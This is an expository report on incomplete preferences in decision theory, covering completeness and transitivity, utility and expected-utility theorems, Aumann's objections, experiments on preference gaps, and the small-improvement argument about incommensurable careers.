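# Incomplete Preferences and Preferences over Overlapping Outcomes in Decision Theory

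## Preference relations, completeness and exclusive alternatives

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and values, where the agent is usually a person but sometimes a firm or a committee. Nearly all the economists, philosophers and statisticians who work on it start from preference, an agent's comparison of one thing with another. From enough comparisons they can build a numerical measure of value, and from that a rule for choosing when the results are uncertain.

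To get that far, they need to assume completeness, which means that the agent can rank any two of the items, if only by calling them equally good. They also need to assume, often without stating it, that the items are mutually exclusive, so that no two can come true together. Neither assumption fits ordinary life very well. People fail to rank things they care about, sometimes even after long thought, and they state preferences between things they could have together.

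The usual starting point is weak preference, written ≽. "A ≽ B" means that the agent regards A as at least as good as B. Two further relations follow by definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. Theorists then usually impose two conditions:

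- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.

For any two items, ≽ may hold in only one direction, in both, or in neither. Completeness rules out the last case. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) describes preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire, which offers three replies for every pair x and y: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. Completeness assumes that the individual answers every question, and "I can't say" is not an available answer.

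A small case shows what a missing answer looks like. A tenant has four flats to choose from and cares about two things.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Walk to work |
|---|---|---|
| a | $700 | 10 minutes |
| b | $800 | 30 minutes |
| c | $1,000 | 15 minutes |
| d | $1,200 | 40 minutes |

Suppose she counts one flat as at least as good as another exactly when it is no more expensive and no further from work. Then a ≻ b, a ≻ c, a ≻ d, b ≻ d and c ≻ d. This leaves only b and c unranked. Because b is cheaper and c is closer to work, neither b ≽ c nor c ≽ b holds. Her preferences are therefore transitive but incomplete. Osborne and Rubinstein call this way of forming preferences the unanimity rule (their example is a parent who ranks one option above another only if all the children agree). The rule always yields a transitive relation, and it leaves a pair unranked whenever two of the considerations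 rank the pair in opposite orders.

The missing preference between b and c does the tenant no harm here, since she can take flat a without comparing the other two. She could also complete her ranking by adding b ≻ c, c ≻ b or b ∼ c, and any of these would keep it transitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many theorists deny that rationality requires completeness, but most of them, following Richard Jeffrey, do require that an agent could complete her preferences without breaking any of the other rules.

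### Two senses of indifference

"I have no preference between b and c" is ambiguous. The tenant may mean that the two flats are equally good. She may also mean that she has not made up her mind, or that she sees no way to weigh rent against walking. The logician Sören Halldén distinguished these readings in his 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"*, where histories of preference logic usually start. He built a formal system on each, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025).

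His Theory A uses equality of value in a positive sense, in which p and q are equal when anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. Theory B uses a negative sense, in which p and q are equal when neither is better than the other.

In Theory B, completeness means only that p is better, q is better, or neither is. This is a truth of logic, so it would hold even for an agent who had never compared anything. In Theory A, completeness is the substantive claim that two items are equal in value whenever neither is better. Halldén listed it among fourteen optional postulates for Theory A.

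Theory B makes completeness true by definition, but it still rules out the tenant's preferences, because both theories also require equality to be transitive. Suppose a fifth flat, b⁺, is just like b except that its rent is $790. The tenant prefers b⁺ to b because it is cheaper, but she still prefers neither b⁺ nor c to the other. Theory B therefore counts b⁺ as equal to c, and c as equal to b. Transitivity then makes b⁺ equal to b, which contradicts her preference for the lower rent. Theory A avoids this contradiction. It does not count b and c as equal, because b⁺ is better than b but not better than c.

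If the list contains only the original four flats, Halldén's positive test counts b and c as equal, because a is better than both, d is worse than both, and there is no other flat to distinguish them. Defining indifference from weak preference avoids this result, because it requires the agent to hold that b is at least as good as c and that c is at least as good as b. Her other comparisons cannot replace those two judgements.

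From here on, indifference means a positive judgement of equal value. A preferential gap is a pair of alternatives for which the agent has neither a strict preference nor indifference, and completeness is the substantive claim that there are no gaps.

Completeness is also trivial on the "revealed preference" view held by some economists, according to which preferring an option is choosing it or being disposed to choose it. If the tenant must sign for b or for c, she will sign for one of them, so she has a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference as a judgement that explains choice. On that understanding, her signature doesn't establish that she has a preference, since she may have signed for c without judging it at least as good as b.

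### What a preference relation compares

Completeness is a condition on any two items that a preference relation compares. These items are called the relation's relata, and a theorist has to state the set of them in advance, because completeness means little otherwise. The plausibility of completeness depends heavily on which set is chosen. According to the entry on decision theory, completeness is fairly compelling for a set of investment portfolios, which resemble one another, and much less so for a set that includes both making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty.

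In most applications the relata are mutually exclusive. The tenant will rent one flat, so taking b rules out taking c. Theorists call such relata "alternatives" and preferences among them "exclusionary preferences". In more abstract work, they make the relata exclusive by describing each one fully. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Two different such descriptions must conflict on some point, so they cannot both be true.

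Combinative preferences are preferences in which the things compared may be compatible, or may include one another. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduces them in *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001) with the example of a listener who prefers orchestral music to chamber music and Baroque music to Romantic. "Orchestral" and "Baroque" both appear in this listener's preferences, but they do not exclude each other, since a piece can be both. This report later discusses the difficult questions of what such statements mean and how they relate to a ranking of particular pieces.

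### Utility functions

A utility function u assigns a number to each item. It represents a preference relation if A ≽ B holds exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Economists before Vilfredo Pareto mostly explained preference by quantities of pleasure. At the start of the twentieth century, Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with the ranking of items. Since then, utility numbers have served as a record of preferences that the agent already has.

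Suppose the tenant decides that b and c are equally good, so that a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d. Osborne and Rubinstein represent a ranking of this form with the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17. The numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters. If she had not ranked b and c against each other, no utility function could have represented her preferences. One of any two real numbers is at least as great as the other, so any numbers assigned to b and c would imply a weak preference that she does not have.

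On a finite set, completeness and transitivity together also guarantee that a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the worst items, meaning those that every item in the set is at least as good as. They then set these aside, assign 2 to the worst of the remaining items, and continue until none are left. If flats b and c are still unranked against each other, the procedure fails at its second step. Flat d gets 1, but there is then no worst flat among a, b and c, because neither b nor c is at least as good as the other.

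Every complete and transitive relation on a finite set has a utility function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory correctly states. The same encyclopedia's entry on preferences mistakenly states that some such relations have none, citing a lexicographic example that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1954. Lexicographic preferences work like the order of words in a dictionary, where a second feature matters only to break ties in the first. On a finite set, a utility function can always represent them. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a viewer who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, far to the left. If r is the row number counted from the screen and c the column number counted from the left, the function 50r − c + 1 represents her preferences, running from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best.

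Debreu's example, which needs infinitely many items, has preferences that are complete and transitive but that no utility function can represent. The items are all the points (x, y) of a square with sides of length 1. A point with a larger x is always better, and if two points have the same x, the one with the larger y is better. For every x, the point (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so a utility function u would have to leave an interval of numbers between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because any point with a larger x is better than every point with a smaller one. Each interval would contain a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as values of x between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because the values of x, unlike the rational numbers, cannot be put in a numbered list.

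### Lotteries and expected utility

A ranking does not show how much better one item is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to infer this from preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and that of Amsterdam at 0, we can find the utility of Bangkok by varying the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. This calculation treats a lottery as worth its expected utility, which is the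 sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by the prize's probability. Here that is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences permit this treatment. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent ranks every pair of lotteries.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
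- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the ranking of L and M as it was.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility as the second. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

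In outline, the proof first uses completeness and transitivity to rank the outcomes from worst to best. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome and some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, so we can compare two lotteries by comparing their chances.

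Completeness here requires more than a ranking of outcomes. A traveller might rank the three cities without hesitation, prefer Bangkok to the lottery when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, and prefer the lottery when the chance is above 0.8, but neither prefer one nor be indifferent in between. Her preferences over the cities are complete, but her preferences over lotteries have many gaps, so no single number measures what Bangkok is worth to her. Completeness rules out such preferences because it requires a verdict on every pair from an infinite stock of lotteries, most of which no one will ever face. Robert Aumann set out to do without this axiom in 1962.

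Completeness concerns how much of a set the agent has ranked, while exclusivity concerns what the set contains. Neither implies the other, and all four combinations are possible. The cinema-goer's preferences are exclusionary and complete, and the tenant's are exclusionary and incomplete. Jeffrey's decision theory assumes that the agent ranks all the propositions she considers possible, including pairs such as "it rains" and "it rains and we go to the beach", where the second cannot be true without the first, so her preferences are combinative and complete. Hansson's listener prefers orchestral music to chamber music and Baroque to Romantic, but she may not have ranked Baroque chamber music against Romantic orchestral music, in which case her preferences are combinative and incomplete.

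## Aumann's objections to completeness and the experimental evidence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern included completeness among their axioms but had little confidence in it. They grant that a person may be unable to say either which of two alternatives he prefers or that the two are equally desirable, and that allowing for such cases "may even in a way be more realistic", in a passage quoted at the start of *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020). They call it "very dubious" in the 1953 edition of their book whether an idealisation that treats the axiom as valid is "appropriate or even convenient", as noted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021).

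These doubts concern how well the axiom fits people and how useful it is to a theorist. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, also doubted that people ought to satisfy it. His argument has six steps:

1. An axiom of utility theory can describe how people behave, or it can set a standard for how they should behave.
2. As a description, completeness is inaccurate, but so are other axioms.
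3. As standards, the other axioms are acceptable.
4. As a standard, completeness demands a definite comparison between every two lotteries, even when there are only a few basic prizes.
5. For some pairs of lotteries, a person can decline to make the comparison without being irrational.
6. Rationality therefore does not require completeness, which is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

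Someone who has never ranked A against B violates completeness, but she has made no conflicting judgements that she would have to revise. Violating transitivity is different, because someone who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A has made three judgements that conflict, so she has to give one up.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which Aumann supports with three kinds of case. First, some choices are highly hypothetical, and a person who will never face them may feel that he cannot reach an "honest" decision about them. Second, some choices are too complex for intuitive insight, and he may prefer to make no decision. Third, he sometimes has a rough preference but no exact one. For example, he prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery that gives a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and he prefers the lottery if the two chances are swapped. But he is unwilling to say exactly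 what chance of tea would make the lottery as good as the cocoa.

The cocoa case is the hardest of the three to dismiss. A defender of completeness can say that the complex cases reveal the limits of human reasoners, and that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would not find them complex, but cocoa, coffee and tea are already familiar and simple. We also cannot describe the drinker as indifferent over a whole range of chances. His two stated preferences imply, by transitivity and independence, that he prefers tea to coffee, so each extra per cent of tea improves the lottery. As with flat b at its two rents, two lotteries cannot both be exactly as good as the cocoa if he prefers one of them to the other. He therefore has at most one break-even point, and if he has none, he has preference gaps over a whole range of chances.

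A defender of completeness might still say that the break-even point exists but the drinker has not found it yet. That is believable if he would settle on 60% after a moment's thought and stick to it. It is harder to believe if his answer would change from day to day, because then nothing about his tastes seems to make any one number right.

Karni and Vierø give an example with higher stakes. A patient has to choose between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70% quality of life and one that offers 15 more years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second. If she accepts multiplication as the right way to combine the two, she will prefer the first. If she doesn't, the numbers give her no reason to prefer either treatment, and she may well have no preference, even though the choice is real and easy to understand.

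### The objection that people always choose

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that people do choose. The patient will have one treatment or the other, and the drinker will take one of the cups. On the revealed-preference view, whatever they choose is what they weakly prefer, so their preferences are complete.

Danan (2005), in the summary of his doctoral thesis, explains why choices between two options cannot show whether a person's preferences are complete. If we assume that they are, we can infer them from what she picks. Without that assumption we can't, because someone who is undecided between x and y will still pick one if she has to, and a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice. A forced choice is therefore no evidence for completeness, although the objector concludes from the same observation that gaps in preference make no difference to behaviour.

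One reply is that forced choices need not come from a ranking. If they did, they should be consistent with a single ranking, but the mathematicians Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the related point that surveys allowing only two answers treat a choice made in conflict or indifference as though the person endorsed it as firmly as a decisive judgement.

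Another reply is that people often avoid choosing when they can. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither because he could not decide between them, although he would happily have bought either had it been the only one there. People also toss coins or stay with what they have. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, an investor who holds a range of probabilities gives up her current position only for one that is better under every probability in the range. Karni and Vierø show, for a simple portfolio problem, that the more incomplete an investor's preferences are, the further prices can move before she trades.

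No fixed ranking of the two encyclopedias and "buy nothing" can produce Schelling's choices. If the objector says that Schelling preferred buying nothing, then he preferred it to either encyclopedia when both were there, but preferred either encyclopedia to buying nothing when only that one was there. The objector could treat "buying nothing when there were two" and "buying nothing when there was one" as different options, but any behaviour fits a complete ranking if we may redescribe options this freely. A better response is that deciding takes effort, and that Schelling may have thought the better encyclopedia not worth the effort of identifying it. This possibility is a problem for most of the experiments described below.

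### How much ranking a choice needs

Preferences need not be complete, even if their purpose is to guide choice. In *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, Hansson (1996) starts from the principles that cases in which preferences guide choices should determine the logic of preference, and that people should avoid spending too much time and effort comparing options. He concludes that guiding a single decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity.

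Suppose a tenant has a list of 20 flats. To choose well, she needs to find one that is at least as good as each of the other 19, which takes 19 comparisons. A complete ranking covers all 190 pairs, and the remaining 171 are pairs of flats she won't rent.

Hansson shows that completeness does follow if we also assume that the same preferences must be able to guide choice after any restriction of the original set. Suppose a tenant is choosing a flat, and other tenants take every one except b and c. Her preferences can guide her choice between these two only if one is at least as good as the other. Any other pair could have been left instead, so she must have ranked every pair.

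The assumption is more reasonable for some sets of options than for others. A tenant with a short list of flats in a busy city may benefit from a ranking that remains usable whichever flats other people take, though the tenant could also wait to compare b with c until they are the only two left. For the infinite set of lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, hardly any of the restrictions will ever occur, which is close to Aumann's point about hypothetical choices. Hansson's derivation therefore supports completeness for agents who must be ready in advance for every way their options might shrink, and for whom the comparisons are not too much work.

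### Experiments in which people can postpone

Experiments can test whether people's preferences are complete, but not whether they ought to be. Because forced choices can't reveal incomplete preferences, experimenters have to offer another response and assume that undecided people will use it and others won't. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

*Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer 2006) reports an experiment in which subjects could postpone their choices. They attended two sessions a week apart. In the first, they faced pairs consisting of a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit to one option immediately and receive a small bonus, or keep both open until the second session. An indifferent subject should take the bonus, since she loses nothing by choosing now, so the bonus distinguishes indifference from incomplete preferences.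 The amount of indecision was significantly different from zero and stable across lotteries of different riskiness, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

The conclusion depends on the assumption that people give up money to postpone a choice only if they are undecided. Someone with complete preferences today might expect her tastes or finances to change within a week and pay a little to postpone the choice. She might also want time to work out what the lottery is worth to her.

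Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They showed students at St Andrews all 26 possible menus of two or more items from a set of five headsets. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. For example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. Winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

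After exclusions, 154 of the 282 subjects were free to defer. Of these, 35% deferred at least once, and they did so at nearly half the menus on average. One subject chose headsets v and z when each was offered separately with w and y, but deferred whenever v and z appeared together, either alone or with w and y. Schelling behaved the same way in the bookshop, and the behaviour is consistent with ranking v and z above the others but not against each other. A model with incomplete preferences fitted 81% of the deferring subjects better than the standard model did, although it fitted only 30% perfectly.

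Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested Luce and Raiffa's remark. Of the subjects who had to choose, 57% made choices free of any reversal or cycle, against 71% of those who could defer. Compulsion may not have caused all of the extra inconsistency, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of simulated random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus. The corrected scores were 0.57 and 0.61, so most of the 14-point difference disappeared. A third experiment, with lotteries, found no significant overall difference between the groups.

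A personality questionnaire gives somewhat better evidence. Among the third of subjects who described themselves as most indecisive, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

Deferring may still have other causes. In the first experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before the final choice, so they may have paid the £1 to learn more about them. Subjects in the second experiment could not do this, and about as many deferred. But they may have been putting off the effort of thinking. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

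These subjects could each pick only one headset, so the design also does little to separate gaps from ties. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects could select several items from a menu, so a person who liked two items equally could say so. Models with stable preferences, which could include ties, gaps or both, explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well. Some of those subjects may have had complete preferences, so this figure isn't the share of people with gaps.

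### Experiments in which people can randomise

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered subjects a choice between two urns, each holding 100 balls that were red or black. A subject won €15 if the ball drawn from the urn used for payment was her chosen colour. Urn B held an unknown mixture of the colours. Urn A held a known mixture, and its number of red balls fell from 100 to zero in steps of five over 21 questions. In each question the subject could choose A, choose B, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for her.

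A subject who puts a single value on the unknown urn can be indifferent at most once, since urn A gets better or worse with every step. About half the subjects ticked the middle option more than once. Subjects hardly ever did this when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

But a person with complete preferences might repeatedly tick the middle option because she likes to randomise. Splitting her chances between a known urn and an unknown one is a kind of hedge. Cettolin and Riedl therefore added an experiment to the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), aimed at subjects who had shown this pattern. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, subjects had to pay a small amount to randomise. Someone who wants the mixture should be willing to pay, unlike someone who cannot rank the urns.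 About half of the repeated randomisers behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third behaved as though they liked randomising, and the rest were compatible with both. So the behaviour of about a quarter of all subjects suggests incomplete preferences. Even this figure may include some who liked to randomise, but not enough to pay the price.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tried instead to exclude hedging by logic. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, a subject stated what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet, and she could answer with a range. The computer drew a lottery at random. If its chance of winning was above her range, she got the lottery, and if it was below, she got the bet. If it was inside her range, a fair random draw decided between the two. In a further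 question, she could bet on the left shape, the right shape, or a mixture.

Suppose a subject answers "45% to 55%" for both shapes. Then she prefers tossing a coin between a lottery with a 54% chance of winning and a bet on the left shape to taking the lottery outright, and likewise for the right shape. If her preferences are complete and transitive, and hedging is her only reason to randomise, then an even mixture of the two coin tosses must also be at least as good as the 54% lottery. But that mixture gives her the lottery half the time and otherwise a bet on a shape picked at random, which wins with a chance of exactly 50%. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 52%, and she would have to regard that as at least as good as 54%, so hedging cannot explain her answers.

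Subjects gave at least one range in 41% of all rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their answers were inconsistent even with a very general class of complete preferences that allows for hedging. Some 73% of subjects gave such answers at least once, and 42% did so in three or more of the 12 rounds. When subjects chose to mix their bets, indifference could explain 32% of the cases and hedging another 38%. Neither could explain the remaining 30%.

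This experiment is the most careful of those on randomising, and it pays subjects according to their answers, but its scope is narrow. Everyone prefers more money to less, so subjects could be unsure only about which shape was larger. The gaps in their preferences came from imprecise beliefs, whereas Aumann's cocoa drinker knows all the probabilities and is unsure about his tastes.

### Experiments in which people can say that they do not know

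The simplest method is to ask subjects whether they are unsure. Michèle Cohen and colleagues offered subjects an "I do not know" answer in the 1980s, and about 10% showed indecision, though the experimenter then chose for them, which may have discouraged people from giving that answer. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer let subjects say they were not sure, and 87% did so at least once. Those subjects also had to name a single switching point, and only that point affected their earnings, so they had no financial reason to report accurately the range over which they were unsure.

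*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) asked 639 online subjects to compare pairs of gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for instance, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In each of 50 comparisons, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they did not know. An algorithm then used each subject's answers to predict which of two other gambles she would prefer, and she received that gamble. The algorithm ignored the comparisons in which she had said she did not know. Subjects therefore had a reason to report the preferences they had and not to invent others.

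Thirty-nine percent of subjects said at least once that they did not know, but such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons, and the subject with the most gave 17. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said that they did not know, so subjects evidently understood the difference between being indifferent and not knowing.

Nielsen and Rigotti could also check whether the gaps came from beliefs or tastes. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, against 36% of those who were sure. In two further groups of about 150 subjects each, who knew the probability was a third or a half, 37% reported a gap. Not knowing the odds therefore made little difference, and most subjects with gaps seem to have been unsure of their tastes, that is, of how much risk they would take for how much money.

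Halevy and colleagues object that the method doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in a subject's interest, and that a subject who would like to randomise has no way to convey this to the algorithm. Subjects can also easily avoid thinking by answering "I don't know". The response times are slight evidence against this explanation, because subjects took 10.5 seconds on average to say that they did not know and 8.8 seconds to state a strict preference, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

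Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same subjects answer the same questions without the last two options. In 14% of the cases where a subject had stated a strict preference, she now chose the other gamble. If we count each reversal as a hidden gap in the subject's preferences, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. This figure deserves little weight, because carelessness alone could make almost everyone appear to have gaps. A subject who stated about 45 strict preferences, and had a 14% chance of carelessly reversing each one, would have only about a one in a thousand chance of reversing none.

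The pattern of reversals across questions is better evidence. The share of subjects who reversed on a question had a correlation of about 0.8 with the share who said they did not know. That suggests a common cause, but the cause might only be that some comparisons are hard and people make more mistakes on them. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. A reversal could therefore come from unstable preferences rather than incomplete ones.

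### How common gaps are, and where they occur

| Experiment | What counts as a sign of a gap | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Saying "I do not know" | About 10% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Randomising repeatedly, but not for a price | About 25% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Paying to defer at least once | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Saying "I don't know" at least once | 39% |
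| Halevy and colleagues | Answers that hedging cannot explain, at least once | 73% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Saying "not sure" at least once | 87% |

These percentages do not measure the same thing. A person who faces more questions has more chances to show a gap in their preferences, and people more readily say they are unsure when they lose nothing by it. The share of decisions that show a gap is more informative than the share of people who show one. It was about 3% for Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, and about one in six for both the headsets and the shapes. So in simple settings most people can rank most pairs, but at least a sizeable minority of them can't rank some pairs.

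Nielsen and Rigotti found that when the payoffs of two gambles were close together, subjects called the gambles equal, and when the payoffs were far apart, subjects said they did not know which they preferred. The researchers then hid some of the payoffs from 200 new subjects and wrote others as awkward sums, and the share who reported at least one gap in their preferences rose to 76%.

Halevy and colleagues compared subjects' responses to a pair of squares and to a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape, with 58% right for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But with the squares, half of them put both bets at exactly 50%, as an indifferent person would, and 32% gave a range. With the rectangles, 18% put both bets at 50%, and 54% gave a range. Two squares can be compared by looking at one side of each, but one rectangle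 may be taller and narrower than another, so one has to weigh height against width.

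## Incommensurable options and the small-improvement argument

Some gaps in preference are easier to close than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, of which Hansson is a co-author, distinguishes three kinds:

- Uniquely resolvable: there is one way to close the gap. Usually the person lacks information or has not thought for long enough, and she can discover a ranking that she already has.
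- Multiply resolvable: there are several ways to close the gap, and nothing yet determines which one she will arrive at.
- Irresolvable: the options have advantages that she is unable to put on the same footing. She may be unable to say, for instance, whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

A person with a transitive ranking of a finite set can always extend it to a complete one, even if some of its gaps are irresolvable. She could toss a coin to place the pyramids above or below the panda, but that placement would not express anything she values.

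This classification concerns people, but many philosophers have argued that some gaps come from the options themselves, because neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Their main argument has the same structure as the tenant's difficulty with flat b and its slightly cheaper version, b⁺.

### No common unit and no ranking

Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in conflicting ways. In this report, two options are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if no positive relation, such as being better or equally good, holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, revised in 2025, uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, only for two items when neither is better and they are not equally good. This report calls such items "unranked", since some philosophers believe that they can still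 be comparable.

The idea of incommensurability comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans found that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, as the introduction to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) recounts. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so things can be ranked even when they have no common unit.

The same is true of value. The tenant may have no rate at which she would trade dollars of rent for minutes of walking, but she still prefers flat a to flat d. She may also be able to rank two flats when each is better in one respect. A flat that cost $1 less than c and was three hours' walk from work would plainly be worse than c.

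Regret is not a reliable sign of incomparability either. James Griffin pointed out that people can mistake the loss of something irreplaceable for incomparability. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate still goes without chocolate, and more vanilla does not replace it.

### The argument in steps

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between a career as a lawyer (L) and one as a clarinettist (M). M⁺ is the same musical career with $10 more pay a year.

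1. Neither L nor M is better than the other.
2. M⁺ is better than M.
3. M⁺ is not better than L.
4. Suppose that L and M were equally good. Then M⁺ would be better than something exactly as good as L, so M⁺ would be better than L. This contradicts step 3.
5. L and M are therefore not equally good. Since neither is better, they are unranked.

Step 4 uses transitivity twice. M⁺ is at least as good as M, and M is by supposition at least as good as L, so M⁺ is at least as good as L. If M⁺ is not better than L, then L is at least as good as M⁺. But M is at least as good as L, so by transitivity M is at least as good as M⁺, which contradicts step 2.

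Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still call the careers equally good, by giving up transitivity. Transitivity seems to fail when differences are too small to notice. Imagine a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may call them equally good, although she much prefers the first cup to the thousandth. The careers are different because anyone can notice $10. Giving up transitivity would also not help someone defending utility functions, because equality between numbers is transitive.

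The argument is older than Raz's example. According to *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Luce published a version in 1958 that he attributed to Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. They wrote about preference, and de Sousa used the argument against the completeness axiom. Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied it to value in the mid-1980s. The name "small-improvement argument" comes from Ruth Chang, who defended the argument in *The possibility of parity* (2002).

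Hardly anyone disputes that the musical career is better with the extra $10, but philosophers disagree about the other two premises and about what it means for two careers to be unranked.

### A ranking that nobody knows

One reply is that either L is better, M is better, or they are exactly equal, but we do not know which. If so, steps 1 and 3 cannot both be true. To see why, suppose the difference in value between the two careers is worth some definite amount of yearly pay.

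| True difference | "Neither L nor M is better" | "M⁺ is not better than L" |
|---|---|---|
| M is better by $2,000 | False | False |
| None | True | False |
| L is better by $5 | False | False |
| L is better by $2,000 | False | True |

No row makes both statements true, and no other amount would either. If we accept both, it is because we have confused "I cannot see that L is better" with "L is not better".

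On this reading, there is only one correct way to resolve the gap. That is plausible for some choices, such as when a school-leaver knows little about how either career would turn out. But Andersson and Herlitz argue that more study and expert advice would not settle the hardest cases, such as whether a duty to one's country outweighs a duty to one's mother.

Ignorance also fails to explain why the $10 makes so little difference. Someone who does not know how the careers compare can still estimate the difference in their value. If her estimates average zero, expected-utility reasoning makes her indifferent between L and M, so adding $10 to music should make her prefer it. If they average anything else, she already has a preference. A defender of this reading could reply that she has no precise estimates to average, but then the incompleteness is in her beliefs rather than her values.

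### Vagueness in "better"

The philosopher John Broome holds that unranked options are borderline cases of "better", just as some men are borderline cases of "bald". In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. It treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings, called sharpenings, and counts a sentence as definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. A sharpening of "better career" would fix an exact trade-off between pay, interest and everything else that matters. The rows of the table can then stand for different sharpenings instead of different possible facts.

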